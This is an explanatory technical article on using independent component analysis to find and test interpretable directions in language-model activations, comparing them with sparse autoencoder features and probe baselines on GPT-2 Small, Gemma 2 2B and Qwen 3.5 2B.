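# Using independent component analysis to probe and edit neural network representations

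## What does independent component analysis find in a network's activations?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method that separates a set of measurements into parts that vary independently of one another. In the textbook example, several microphones in a room each record a different mix of the same voices, and ICA recovers the separate voices from the recordings alone. Researchers apply ICA to a neural network's activations, hoping to find parts that match things a person can name, such as a word, a phrase or a topic. They can use such parts as inputs to a classifier or adjust them to change what the network represents.

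An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one position in its input. In a language model, each position is a token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, pass a running vector called the residual stream from layer to layer, and each layer reads from it and adds its own result. In GPT-2 Small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use as a test bed, the residual stream has 768 entries, and a single entry usually means very little on its own.

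ICA is often discussed alongside two other tools for reading activations, probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled examples to predict a property of the input from the activations, such as whether a news article is about sport. An SAE is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compute the strengths of these directions in an activation x as c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. They rebuild the activation as Mᵀc and train M and b to keep both the squared error and the sum of the strengths small. ICA needs no labels either, but it cannot return more directions than x has entries, while an SAE's dictionary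 can hold many more.

### The mixing model

Let x be an activation with the average activation subtracted. ICA assumes that

x = As = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_d s_d

where the numbers s₁ to s_d are the sources and the columns a₁ to a_d of the mixing matrix A are the directions along which the sources enter the activation. The sources are statistically independent, so knowing one of them tells you nothing about the rest. Neither A nor s is known in advance. The task is to find a matrix that turns x back into s, given only a large sample of x.

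Even a perfect ICA solution doesn't determine the scale, sign or order of the sources. Doubling a₁ and halving s₁ gives the same x, so the usual convention is to give every source a variance of 1. Flipping the signs of both a₁ and s₁ also leaves x unchanged, so either side of a component can be called positive. The two sides can respond to quite different text. The order of the components is also arbitrary, because the terms of a sum can be added in any order.

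### Centre, whiten, rotate

The computation first centres the data, then whitens it by multiplying each centred activation x by a matrix K, chosen so that every coordinate of z = Kx has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. Principal component analysis (PCA) provides a suitable K. It finds perpendicular directions in the data. The first captures as much of the variance as any single direction can, and each later direction captures as much as possible of what remains. Dividing each PCA coordinate by its standard deviation whitens the data.

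Whitening narrows the search from an arbitrary matrix to a rotation W. In the model, z = (KA)s, and both z and s have uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, so KA must be a rotation, perhaps with a reflection. In 768 dimensions, a rotation still has 294,528 free angles.

Correlations are no help in choosing among them, because whitened data stay white under every rotation. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, describe ICA as using what whitening leaves behind: skewness, kurtosis and other features of the distribution beyond mean and variance. If all the sources are Gaussian, there is nothing left behind. A cloud of independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variance is perfectly round. Its density depends only on the distance from the centre, so it looks the same from every angle and no rotation is better than any other. (One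 Gaussian source among non-Gaussian ones does no harm, since the others pin it down.)

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a Gaussian distribution, so a direction that blends several non-Gaussian sources looks more Gaussian than a direction that isolates one. ICA therefore looks for the rotation whose coordinates are as far from Gaussian as possible.

FastICA, the algorithm that Aapo Hyvärinen published in 1999, usually measures that distance with the "contrast" function log cosh u. It compares the function's average for a coordinate with the average for a Gaussian, and a gap in either direction counts. With every coordinate rescaled to variance 1, the average is about 0.375 for a Gaussian, 0.098 for a coordinate that is on at 1% of tokens and off at the rest, and 0.434 for a coin flip. The function behaves like u²/2 near zero and like |u| for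 large values, so a single extreme token counts for much less than it would if the algorithm averaged fourth powers.

To find directions with a large gap, FastICA starts from a set of candidate directions in the whitened space. For each candidate w, it scores every activation as u = w·z, then replaces w with the average of z·tanh(u) minus w times the average of 1 − tanh²(u). It then makes all the candidates perpendicular to each other again, and repeats these steps until the directions stop changing. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), the fullest application of ICA to language models so far, writes the objective as maximizing the average log cosh. This formula is loose, since maximizing that average would steer the search away from rare, spiky directions, whose average is low. The fit is still fine because the update above can settle on directions with low averages as well as high ones.

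The reading map, R = WK, turns a centred activation into one signed score per component. Its pseudoinverse, the writing map, converts scores back to activations, which makes edits possible.

PCA and ICA thus start with the same steps but differ in the rotation. If a feature adds 1 to some direction at 1% of tokens, it contributes a variance of only 0.0099, so PCA will rank it low or blend it with whatever else varies nearby. ICA gives every component the same variance and distinguishes components only by the shape of their distributions. PCA directions are also always perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, counts this as a drawback because the underlying features often correlate or overlap. ICA components are perpendicular in the whitened space but need not be in the original activation space.

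### Why selective directions are non-Gaussian

Liu and Han argue that the least Gaussian directions should be meaningful to people because interpretable directions tend to be selective. For example, a direction that responds to legal citations will have values near zero on almost every token and large values on a few, so its distribution has much heavier tails than a Gaussian.

Excess kurtosis puts a number on this. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, minus 3, and the 3 is there so that a Gaussian gets zero. Take a feature that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its variance is p(1−p), and its fourth central moment is p(1−p)(1 − 3p(1−p)). Dividing the fourth moment by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives

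excess kurtosis = 1/(p(1−p)) − 6

At p = 0.01 this is about 95, and at p = 0.001 it is about 995. At p = 0.5 it is −2, the lowest value possible for any distribution.

Mixing features quickly lowers excess kurtosis. If a direction mixes m independent features of this sort in equal parts, its excess kurtosis is 1/m of the value for a single feature, so a mix of 100 features with an excess kurtosis of 95 each has a value below 1. A random direction through 768 such features would have an excess kurtosis of about 0.37 on average, close enough to Gaussian that it would not stand out.

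ICA with the log cosh contrast favours rare features, and FastICA has almost no signal for finding a feature that is on at roughly one token in five. The formula passes through zero at p ≈ 0.21, where the feature's log cosh average is about 0.367, very close to the Gaussian value of 0.375, even though a feature that takes only two values is clearly not Gaussian.

### Word vectors, and a lukewarm baseline

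Researchers first applied ICA to language using word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that represent words regardless of context. Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen ran ICA on tables of words and their contexts in 2010. Musil and Mareček reported meaningful components in word embeddings in 2022 and added an automated test of how interpretable the components are in 2024.

Yamagiwa and colleagues did the broadest of these studies. They ran ICA separately on 300-dimensional embeddings of 50,000 words in each of seven languages, and only then used translated word pairs to match the axes across languages. All seven languages had axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals. To test whether the top words on an axis were related, they added an intruder word to the top five and measured, as a ratio, how far it was from the group. On 300-dimensional English embeddings,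 ICA scored 1.57, compared with 1.13 for PCA and 1.26 for varimax, an older rotation method.

Their translation results are more mixed than the word "universal" in the title suggests. Matching English words to words in five other languages through the ICA axes ranked the correct translation first 19.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% for PCA and 84.7% for a least-squares map trained on translation pairs. When they scrambled each language's embeddings with a random linear transformation, ICA's accuracy fell only to 18.6%, while the supervised methods became much less accurate. ICA is robust to this scrambling because whitening undoes any invertible linear transformation, leaving only a rotation to find.

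ICA had more difficulty with the contextual activations inside a language model. Cunningham and colleagues used ICA as one of the baselines for their SAEs, which they trained on small Pythia models. To score a feature's interpretability, they had GPT-4 describe the feature from text on which it is active, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the feature's activation on other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. They scored 150 features per method and layer. SAE features scored far above the baselines in the early layers, but were only comparable to ICA by layer 4 and minimally better than the baselines in the final layer.

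This result is less unfavorable to ICA than later summaries imply. An appendix to the same paper calls ICA the best of the alternatives tested and links this to heavy tails, since kurtosis correlates weakly with interpretability across SAE features (0.24 in the paper's text, 0.15 in its table). ICA also had less data. It converged so slowly that the researchers ran it on about 4 million residual-stream activations, whereas they trained their autoencoders on 5 to 50 million.

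Liu and Han attribute the weak result to the implementation, an unoptimised scikit-learn routine running on a CPU. Their convergence figures make this plausible, but they did not settle the question because they worked with three other models and never repeated the earlier comparison with a better fit.

### Getting the fit to converge

Liu and Han fitted ICA separately at every layer of GPT-2 Small, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They ran each model on Pile-10k, a sample of 10,000 documents from a large public text corpus, cutting each document off at 1,024 tokens. For each model, they recorded the residual stream after every layer at one million randomly chosen token positions.

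Plain FastICA works poorly on transformer activations because a few tokens have enormous activations that dominate the whitening. The remedy was row normalisation, which divides each activation by its length before centring so that only its direction counts. The drawback is that the components can no longer reflect an activation's length.

The stopping rule was another obstacle. FastICA normally accepts a fit only when every component has settled, meaning its direction has almost stopped changing between iterations (the threshold was 10⁻⁴). With hundreds of components, a few that keep oscillating can cause a whole layer's fit to be rejected. Liu and Han kept the strict rule where it succeeded and otherwise accepted a layer once 95% of its components had settled, flagging the rest as unstable. The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers they accepted under each setting.

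| Activations in the fit | Raw, strict rule | Normalised, strict rule | Raw, with 95% rule | Normalised, with 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

The main improvement is in the bottom row, where the number of successful layers rises from 2 to 10 and total iterations fall from 3,492 to 2,741. Normalisation alone raises the number of layers from 2 to 8. The other two come from a more lenient definition of success, the 95% rule, which allows up to 38 unsettled components in a layer of 768. At 100,000 activations, however, normalisation added no layers under either rule.

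Convergence doesn't show that the components are correct, either. The fit converged for nine layers on a sample of 1,000 activations, which is hardly more points than GPT-2 Small has dimensions. In a sample that small, some directions will look strongly non-Gaussian by chance, and the optimiser can converge on them. A stricter test is whether a second fit, from a different random start or on new text, returns the same components. Barez and colleagues include agreement across random seeds among the criteria they propose for interpretability methods in general.

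Many layers converged at full size. For layers that still failed to converge, Liu and Han halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16. They modelled their code on the standard FastICA interface, where asking for fewer components makes the whitening step keep only the directions of largest variance. If their version does the same, a halved layer loses its low-variance half before ICA begins, which brings back the bias of PCA that ICA was supposed to avoid.

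### How non-Gaussian the components are

Liu and Han measured excess kurtosis on a million normalised activations per layer for three kinds of direction: 32,768 random directions, the dictionary directions of publicly released SAEs, and the ICA components. In all three models, it was near zero for the random directions, clearly higher for the SAE directions, and higher still for the ICA components. On their project page for *ICA Lens* (2026), they write only that ICA "typically" exceeds the SAE directions.

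ICA's top score is unsurprising, because ICA optimises for non-Gaussianity and the test text came from the same corpus as the text used to fit it. The score confirms that the optimiser worked. The SAE result is more interesting because the dictionaries were not trained to have heavy tails but have them anyway, which is decent evidence that heavy tails accompany whatever SAEs pick up. The comparison probably understates how heavy-tailed SAE features are, because it projected activations onto the dictionary directions. An SAE computes a feature's strength with its encoder and cuts off everything below a threshold, which makes the distribution spikier.

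Excess kurtosis varies widely between components. Liu and Han list it for 150 randomly drawn components, next to the label that a human annotator gave each one, and the values run from −1.1 to 298. The highest value belongs to a component for the word "after" in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. An on-off feature would need to be on at about one token in 300 to have the same kurtosis. Kurtosis is a poor guide to whether a person can interpret an individual component. The annotator could not work out what one Gemma component with a kurtosis of 75 responded to. Another component had a kurtosis of only 1.2, and the annotator confidently labelled it as responding to sentences of the type "during such a time, something changed".

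### Features that break the assumptions

The main theoretical objection to this use of ICA is that a network's features may not fit its mixing model. Barez and colleagues point out that ICA provably recovers the sources if activations are linear mixtures of independent sources, and that classical ICA requires exactly as many sources as dimensions. They doubt that activations meet either condition.

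The doubt about whether ICA can find enough features comes from the superposition hypothesis, which motivated SAEs. As Cunningham and colleagues explain it, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular, so long as few of them are active at once. ICA cannot list them all because it finds at most one component per dimension, which limits it to 768 per layer in GPT-2 Small. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, Liu and Han's comparison SAE has a dictionary of about 16,000 directions. Even with just three sparse features pointing 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, ICA returns two axes, and at least one feature has to appear as a blend of both. Liu and Han accept this limit and present ICA as a quick first look at a layer, with SAEs for the finer detail.

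Heavy tails can still help identify features in superposition. Cunningham and colleagues note that interference from many other active features should add up to something roughly Gaussian, so a real feature should stand out by its heavier tails. By this reasoning, ICA can find some of the features in a layer with superposition, presumably those with the heaviest tails, but will miss or merge the rest.

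Independence is the harder assumption to defend. Words about banks, sums of money and company names appear in the same articles, so a model that tracks all three will have correlated features. FastICA returns the least Gaussian basis it can find whether or not independent sources exist, and it forces the scores to be uncorrelated across the sample. The same issue came up in brain imaging, where the title of a 2009 paper by Daubechies and colleagues states that ICA "does not select for independence". It is therefore safest to describe an ICA component as an unusually non-Gaussian direction in the activations. The fit cannot establish whether that direction is also one of the network's own features, and Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or a method with a lot of unused potential.

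## What does the signed score of a component tell us?

Once the fit is done, the reading map R turns any activation from the same layer into a list of scores:

s = R(x/‖x‖ − μ)

Here x is the raw activation, ‖x‖ is its length, and μ is the average of the length-normalised activations in the fitting sample. A score near zero means the activation is close to average along that component, and a large score of either sign means it is unusual.

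### Standard deviations

Whitening and rotation leave every component with a variance of 1, so a score is the number of standard deviations from the component's mean over the fitting corpus. A score of −22 is 22 standard deviations below that mean. *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2*, the notes to a separate fit of GPT-2 Small on about 5.5 million tokens, describes the same steps, with no rescaling afterwards.

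Values 22 standard deviations from the mean are routine in heavy-tailed data, though they would never occur in practice in Gaussian data. An on-off feature that is on with probability p scores √((1−p)/p) standard deviations when it is on. This is about 22 for a feature that is on at one token in 500 and only 4.4 for one that is on at one token in 20, although both are fully on. A score therefore reflects rarity as well as strength, so comparing scores between components is risky. Liu and Han rank the components at each token by absolute score, which favours components that are rarely active.

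An on/off feature that is on at a fraction p of tokens has a score of −√(p/(1−p)) when it is off, so a score of zero doesn't mean "off" either. The off score is about −0.04 for a feature that is on at one token in 500, but −1 for a feature that is on half the time.

According to the notes to the larger fit, scores are not probabilities, and a component number applies only to one layer of one fit. For example, component 192 in the first layer responds to "after" in the fit that Liu and Han analysed, but it may respond to something else in the 5.5-million-token fit.

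### Positive and negative sides

The "after" component scores about −22 on the word "after", but the sign is arbitrary, so a refit could just as well give +22. The positive and negative sides of a component can respond to different text, so Liu and Han label each side separately.

For a rare on-off feature, only one side of the component has a meaning to label, because all the tokens without the feature score just across zero. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024), citing Musil and Mareček, reports that components of word embeddings are nearly always interpretable on only one side. It is less clear whether this also holds for contextual activations. In their random audit, Liu and Han labelled only each component's dominant side, the one with the single largest absolute score, so they did not measure how often the weaker side is interpretable.

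### Testing a label on matched sentences

A label such as "after" or "gaming language" is a guess about what drives the score. To test it, Liu and Han wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar sentences that should not, then ran both through the model. The table gives some of their results for GPT-2 Small. L0/C192 means component 192 in layer 0, the first layer. The rank is the component's place when all components are ranked by absolute score at the target token.

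| Component and label | Sentence | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0/C192, "after" | A puppy runs after a ball | −22.7 | 1 |
| | The same, with "through" for "after" | +1.5 | 21 |
| | A child plays outside after finishing homework | −22.4 | 1 |
| | The same, with "when" for "after" | −1.0 | 18 |
| L10/C368, gaming language | Advice on when to fight in a team game | +21.5 | 1 |
| | Advice of the same shape about leaving before dinner | +0.2 | 634 |
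| | A tank and healers get overwhelmed | +16.4 | 1 |
| | A manager and a team get overwhelmed | −0.3 | 471 |
| L7/C17, scientific research and citation | A reference-list entry for a 2017 paper | −16.0 | 1 |
| | A prose sentence about the same paper | +0.1 | 639 |

The "after" test is the cleanest, since only one word changes. In the gaming test, the target token in the sentence about the tank is "by", which has nothing to do with games, yet it scores 16.4. The component must be responding to the surrounding text. But the control sentences replace nearly all the game vocabulary, so they don't show whether the component responds to video games or to fighting. A battle scene from a fantasy novel would have helped separate the two.

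The citation test is evidence against part of the component's label. If the component responded to scientific research, the prose sentence about the paper should have scored well above 0.1. The component seems to respond to the format of a reference list.

Liu and Han explain on their project page that they revise a label when these tests give weak scores or low ranks. That is a good way to find a label, but it means the published tests come after the labels were revised until they passed. Tests on new sentences, written by someone who hadn't worked on the label, would be stronger evidence.

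### The audit of 150 components

Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each of their three models to find out how many a person can label. The draw included the embedding layer's fixed token vectors. For each component, an annotator read the highest-scoring tokens in context, proposed a label and tested it on new prompts. When the pattern was ambiguous, the annotator also looked at examples with middling, near-zero and opposite-sign scores.

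Of the 150 components, 142 were labelled, 127 of them with high confidence. Allowing for sampling error alone, the high-confidence share could be from about 78% to 90%. Seven of the 142 labels were low-confidence, which the annotators defined as explaining only part of the behaviour. Five of the eight components that nobody could label came from Qwen. Some of those eight may be noise, because ICA fills some components with noise when the data have fewer sources than dimensions, as *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* points out.

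Most of the labels describe simple patterns. The annotators classed 54 components as responding to particular words, 33 to short phrases, 11 to surface forms such as an initial letter, and 20 to sentence-level patterns. The remaining 25 include broader or stranger patterns, such as Turkish text, immigration policy, and references to one of two alternatives the text has just introduced.

A second auditor then checked the 127 high-confidence labels, writing new prompts for each and scoring it from 0 to 10. The auditor judged 121 labels supported and the other 6 partly supported, and gave 112 of the 127 a score of at least 8.

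That pass rate is very high, but the bar was fairly low. The citation component from the table scored 9, yet the auditor revised its label to "scientific reference-title final period", which is much narrower than scientific research because it covers only the full stop at the end of a title. The auditor also narrowed "Legal case citation" to the whitespace in legal case citations and gave the original label a 7.

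Liu and Han call the second audit independent, but the auditor saw the first label and the evidence behind it before writing any prompts. They don't identify the annotators or report how often two people working separately would choose the same label. It would be easy to run a blind version in which someone sees only the label and tries to pick the high-scoring tokens out of a mixed list. The sample also left out components that had not converged.

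The biggest gap is that nobody labelled random directions under the same protocol, so there is no baseline for the 127 out of 150. Any direction has 20 highest-scoring tokens among a million, and a patient annotator may find something they have in common.

The published list of components offers a partial substitute. Ten of the 150 have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, not far above what a random direction would have. Only one of those ten got a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140. So the annotators did not find patterns in everything, and a very low kurtosis is a sign that a component may not be interpretable, even if a high one guarantees little. But ten is a small sample, and the annotators' browsing tool showed each component's kurtosis next to its examples, so they could see which components looked unpromising.

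### How much preceding text a component needs

The word "after" can activate its component without any help, but a component for video-game talk needs some context. Liu and Han measure the difference with what they call the effective receptive field (ERF), roughly the shortest run of text that brings the component back. They compute it as follows:

1. Find the token with the component's largest absolute score, and note the sign.
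2. Collect every example with the same sign and more than half that score. This usually gives about 20 examples.
3. For each example, run the model on the target token alone, then on the last two tokens, then the last three, up to 11.
4. Stop at the first length where the component has its original sign and ranks among the top 15 by absolute score. If no length works, record 11 and flag the example as unrecovered.
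5. Average the lengths over all the examples.

By this measure the "after" component has an ERF of 1.0, the citation component 2.0 and the gaming component 3.2. A Gemma component for repeated identifiers with rising numbers has an ERF of 9.2.

The rule in step 4 does not require the score itself to recover, and the prompt tests show how lenient this is. On one control sentence, which mentions a citation in ordinary prose, the citation component scored −2.1 and ranked 14th. Liu and Han chose that sentence as one that should not activate the component, which scored −9.5 and −16.0 on reference-list entries. The ERF rule would still count −2.1 as a recovery, because it has the right sign and ranks in the top 15. ERF values are therefore probably too short, at least for some components. The rule is also stricter for larger models, because 15 components are 2% of GPT-2 Small's 768 but only 0.7%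 of a full set of 2,304 in Gemma. The project's *Future projects* page describes ERF as a heuristic and leaves robustness tests and other recovery rules for later work.

With that caution, the pattern across layers is believable. Early layers contain mostly components that need one or two tokens. Context-dependent components become more common in later layers, but many single-word components remain. The components with the longest ERFs are often most common in the middle layers.

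ERF also falls as excess kurtosis rises, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Liu and Han use this to explain why Cunningham and colleagues found heavy-tailed features somewhat easier to interpret. A component for a single word has a heavy-tailed distribution, and its top 20 examples all show that word. When a component depends on something eight tokens back, the cause may not be visible in the examples. The audit is consistent with this explanation, since seven of the eight components without a label had an ERF above 4.

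Correlations of that size leave most of the variation unexplained, and some components are striking exceptions. One Qwen component has a kurtosis of 184 and was still unrecovered at 11 tokens. The annotator guessed, with low confidence, that it responds to a memorised string of code.

### Four banks

A single token usually scores highly on several components. Liu and Han show this with a short paragraph in which the word "bank" appears four times. Maya deposits a check at a bank, sits on a grassy bank by the river, and then thinks about both meanings of the word, "first a bank with counters, accounts, and vaults", then a bank of earth. They list the five components with the largest absolute scores on each "bank" at the embedding layer and at every second or third layer after it, depending on the model.

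In GPT-2 Small's embedding layer, the four lists are identical because the model hasn't yet mixed in any context. They include components for banks and mortgages, for rooms and places, and for the letter B. By layer 10 the lists differ. The first "bank" has components for departments, investment and the dollar sign, while the grassy "bank" has ones for crouching and sitting, body movement, and areas or fields. No single component represents the riverbank. The change is gradual, with a financial component still among the top five for the grassy "bank" at layers 6 and 8.

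The fourth "bank" means a bank of earth, but its layer-10 list includes departments and investment, which looks like a mistake. GPT-2 Small processes text from left to right, so the context at that token includes the counters and vaults but not the earth. This explanation is plausible, though Liu and Han give it after seeing the result. Mentioning the earth before the word would test it. The same thing happens in Qwen, where at layer 18 a component for checking accounts leads the list for the first, third and fourth "bank" and is missing from the second.

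The top five components are also only a small part of a token's representation. In a full GPT-2 Small fit, the squared scores on a token add up to 768 on average, because each of the 768 components has a variance of 1. Five scores of 5 would contribute 125, or about 16% of that total. Which components make the top five also depends on the ranking, which favors rare features.

A word can score highly on several components even without context. In Qwen's embedding layer, "queen" scores highly on components for royalty, women and the letter Q, while "king" scores highly on the same royalty component and on one for the letter K. The familiar description of the two words as royalty plus a gender leaves out spelling.

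### How components compare with SAE features

If ICA and SAEs both find a model's real features, they should find some of the same ones. For each ICA component's direction, Liu and Han looked for the closest match in a public SAE dictionary for the same layer. They measured closeness by the absolute cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular.

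Most components had a moderate match. From the 50 audited components in each model, they published the ones with the lowest, median and highest cosine:

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 (water) | 0.44 ("after") | 0.75 (conditional repetition) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 ("71" in case numbers) | 0.43 (accusations of bad behaviour) | 0.73 (female-centred narrative) |
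| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 (a certain name) | 0.42 (study protocols) | 0.68 (either/or constructions) |

These numbers should be compared with what chance would produce, but Liu and Han don't give that baseline. A dictionary has many thousands of directions, so some matching happens by luck. If 30,000 directions were chosen at random in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the best match for any given direction would still have a cosine of about 0.15. For Gemma and its dictionary of about 16,000 directions, the figure is just under 0.09. The lowest values in the table are therefore no better than chance. The median values are well above chance. Still, a cosine of 0.43 is an angle of about 65 degrees, so the two directions are related but far from the same.

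A component and its matching SAE feature can respond to the same text even when their cosine is low. Liu and Han took each component's highest-scoring token and checked whether the matching SAE feature was active there. It was active in six cases and inactive in the three with the lowest cosine. For "after", the SAE feature was the most active in the dictionary, despite a cosine of only 0.44. This was a spot check of one token per component.

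Close matches can also be used to check labels. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, describes the nearest match to Gemma's "female-centred narrative" component as positive affirmations and encouragement. Liu and Han tested that feature on a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel and beauty, and its activation was 99.5. Making the subject male lowered this to 77.0, and a sentence about a man who loves cars, football and video games gave 40.75. They conclude that the feature is closer to gendered narrative than to encouragement. That seems right, but "female-centred" may also be too narrow a label, since changing the subject's gender lowered the activation by less than a quarter and changing the hobbies produced a larger drop.

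ICA scores and SAE features also look different when plotted along a sentence. In a sentence about Maya's trip to the bank, most of the strongest SAE features peak on one token or a short span. A financial ICA component in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small stays active through "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", and remains near zero in a sentence about studying at a library. Liu and Han take this as a sign that ICA picks up broader context. But some of the difference arises because ICA scores have no threshold, so they show small changes from word to word that an SAE cuts off. Plotting the SAE directions as linear readouts, without their encoder, would show how much of the smoothness is specific to ICA.

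## How are signed scores used as probe features, and how well do they work?

A signed score belongs to a single token, but a classifier often has to judge a whole text, for example whether a news article is about world affairs. To classify whole texts, Liu and Han use sparse probing, one of eight tests for comparing SAEs in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). A sparse probe uses only the k features that best separate the classes, for some small k. If it predicts well, a few of the features correspond closely to the concept.

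### From token scores to a text classifier

AG News is a collection of news articles sorted into four topics, one of which is World. SAEBench treats the World articles as positive examples and the rest as negative ones. With ICA scores as the features, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on each article and record the activation at every token in the chosen layer, leaving out special tokens such as the marker that opens a text.
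2. Convert each activation to signed scores with the reading map.
3. Split each score s into two features, f⁺ = max(s, 0) and f⁻ = max(−s, 0). A score of −3 becomes (0, 3).
4. Average each feature over all the tokens in the article.
5. On the training articles, compare each feature's mean for World with its mean for the other topics, and rank the features by the size of the difference.
6. Train a linear probe on the top k features and measure its accuracy on articles it hasn't seen.

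*AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on SAEs whose features can be negative as well as positive, gives the settings for a very similar test. It uses 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples per task, cuts texts off at 128 tokens, and trains a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Averaging each feature over tokens worked slightly better there than taking its maximum.

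Averaging dilutes rare events. A token that scores 22 on a component adds only 0.17 to the average over 128 tokens. This increase is still noticeable on a heavy-tailed component, because most other tokens score close to zero.

Component 290 in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, which Liu and Han's annotator labelled "Geopolitical conflicts", is a natural candidate for the World probe to select. But Liu and Han don't list the components that the probes selected, so the World probe might rely on geopolitics or on something less interesting, such as how news agencies format their opening lines.

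### What the split preserves

The split makes ICA scores nonnegative, like ordinary SAE features. It also keeps information that would be lost if SAEBench averaged the signed scores directly. The table shows three articles with two tokens each.

| Token scores | Average signed score | Average of f⁺ | Average of f⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 and −4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +4 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

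The first two articles have the same average signed score, although the component responds strongly to both tokens of one and to neither token of the other. The split features distinguish them because their averages preserve the average absolute score as well as the average signed score. Both can be recovered from the averages of f⁺ and f⁻, since f⁺ − f⁻ = s and f⁺ + f⁻ = |s|.

The scores have to be split before they are averaged. If SAEBench averaged first, the article with +4 and −4 would get a score of 0, which splits into (0, 0). Liu and Han describe splitting first. SAEBench averages "token-level feature activations", which for ICA are the split scores.

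Splitting scores into f⁺ and f⁻ will make little difference for many components. For example, an on-off feature that is on at 1% of tokens in the fitting corpus scores about 9.95 when on and −0.10 when off. If it is on at 3% of tokens in World articles and 0.5% in the others, f⁺ averages about 0.30 for World and 0.05 for the rest, while f⁻ averages about 0.097 and 0.100. The gap is 99 times as large for f⁺, but the average signed score would have worked just as well, because it increases linearly with the fraction of tokens at which the feature is on.

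The split helps when the two sides of a component respond to different things and both can occur in one article. However, each side takes up one of the k places. Suppose a component averages +0.3 in World articles, from positive scores only, and −0.3 in Sports articles, from negative scores only. A single signed feature would separate the two topics by 0.6. Each side alone separates them by only 0.3, so the probe needs two places to get the full gap. This matters most at k = 1, the setting that Karvonen and colleagues emphasise because one feature per concept is easiest for a person to interpret.

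### Why the probe has to be sparse

A dense probe, which uses every feature, can't reveal much about the quality of ICA components. If w holds the weights of a linear probe on the unsplit scores and b is its constant, then

w·s + b = (Rᵀw)·(x/‖x‖ − μ) + b

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the normalised activation. With a full set of components, R is invertible, so every linear probe on the normalised activation also has an exact equivalent on the scores. This still holds after averaging over tokens, because averaging is linear. The best possible accuracy is therefore the same for ICA scores, a full set of PCA scores and the normalised activations. Accuracy can still differ slightly in practice, because training usually penalises large weights and whitening changes which directions need them.

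One complication is that splitting each score into positive and negative sides adds information about its absolute value, which is not a linear function of the score. A dense probe on all 1,536 sides of a full GPT-2 Small fit could therefore use information that a linear probe on the averaged activation lacks. But splitting the coordinates of a randomly rotated basis would also add absolute values, so a gain from this source would not be evidence for ICA in particular.

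Layers whose full-size fits failed have fewer components than dimensions, and this seems to have happened often in Gemma 2 2B. Liu and Han's random audit drew 47 components from Gemma's residual stream, and none has an index number above 890. That would be almost impossible if every layer had the full 2,304 components. Most Gemma layers in the study probably had 1,152 or fewer, so their scores leave out part of the activation. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, the notes to a later release, lists all 2,304 components and exactly 50 iterations for every layer. Those fits seem to have stopped at a fixed limit rather than because they converged.

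When k is small, the choice of basis matters a great deal. A single feature is enough if World articles differ from the rest along one component, but no five components will capture a difference spread evenly over a hundred. Karvonen and colleagues tested the effect of the basis by probing on k individual entries of the residual stream in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy was 0.65, significantly lower than with any SAE they tested.

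### ICA against SAEs and other bases

Liu and Han ran the test on SAEBench's eight default datasets and averaged the results over two layers per model: layers 6 and 10 in GPT-2 Small, and layers 12 and 20 in both Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. *AbsTopK* divides its tasks into professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and topics, which gives a fair idea of what such a suite covers.

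They compared ICA with four alternatives:

- Public SAEs, such as Google's Gemma Scope, are the standard large dictionaries.
- Matryoshka SAEs have nested dictionaries, so a researcher can keep only the first part and still have a working, smaller dictionary. Liu and Han included them to find out whether a small dictionary is an advantage in itself. Released versions existed only for Gemma, so this comparison covers layer 12 of that model and nothing else.
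- Inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA) builds a dictionary with much less training than an SAE needs.
- PCA shows whether variance would serve as well as non-Gaussianity.

The results are curves of test accuracy against k, with no table of scores. In all three models, ICA is competitive with the public SAEs and consistently more accurate than PCA and ITDA. In layer 12 of Gemma, it also beats the reduced Matryoshka dictionaries. This is a good result for a method that offers far fewer directions to choose from, and it suggests that ICA is more than a weak baseline.

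ICA's near tie with SAEs is not strong evidence that its features are equally good, because the test is not very sensitive. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs of quite different designs and sizes all score within a narrow range. The scores are also noisy. Chanin (2026) estimates in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that two single runs have to differ by about 0.035 at k = 1, or 0.012 at k = 5, before the gap can be trusted.

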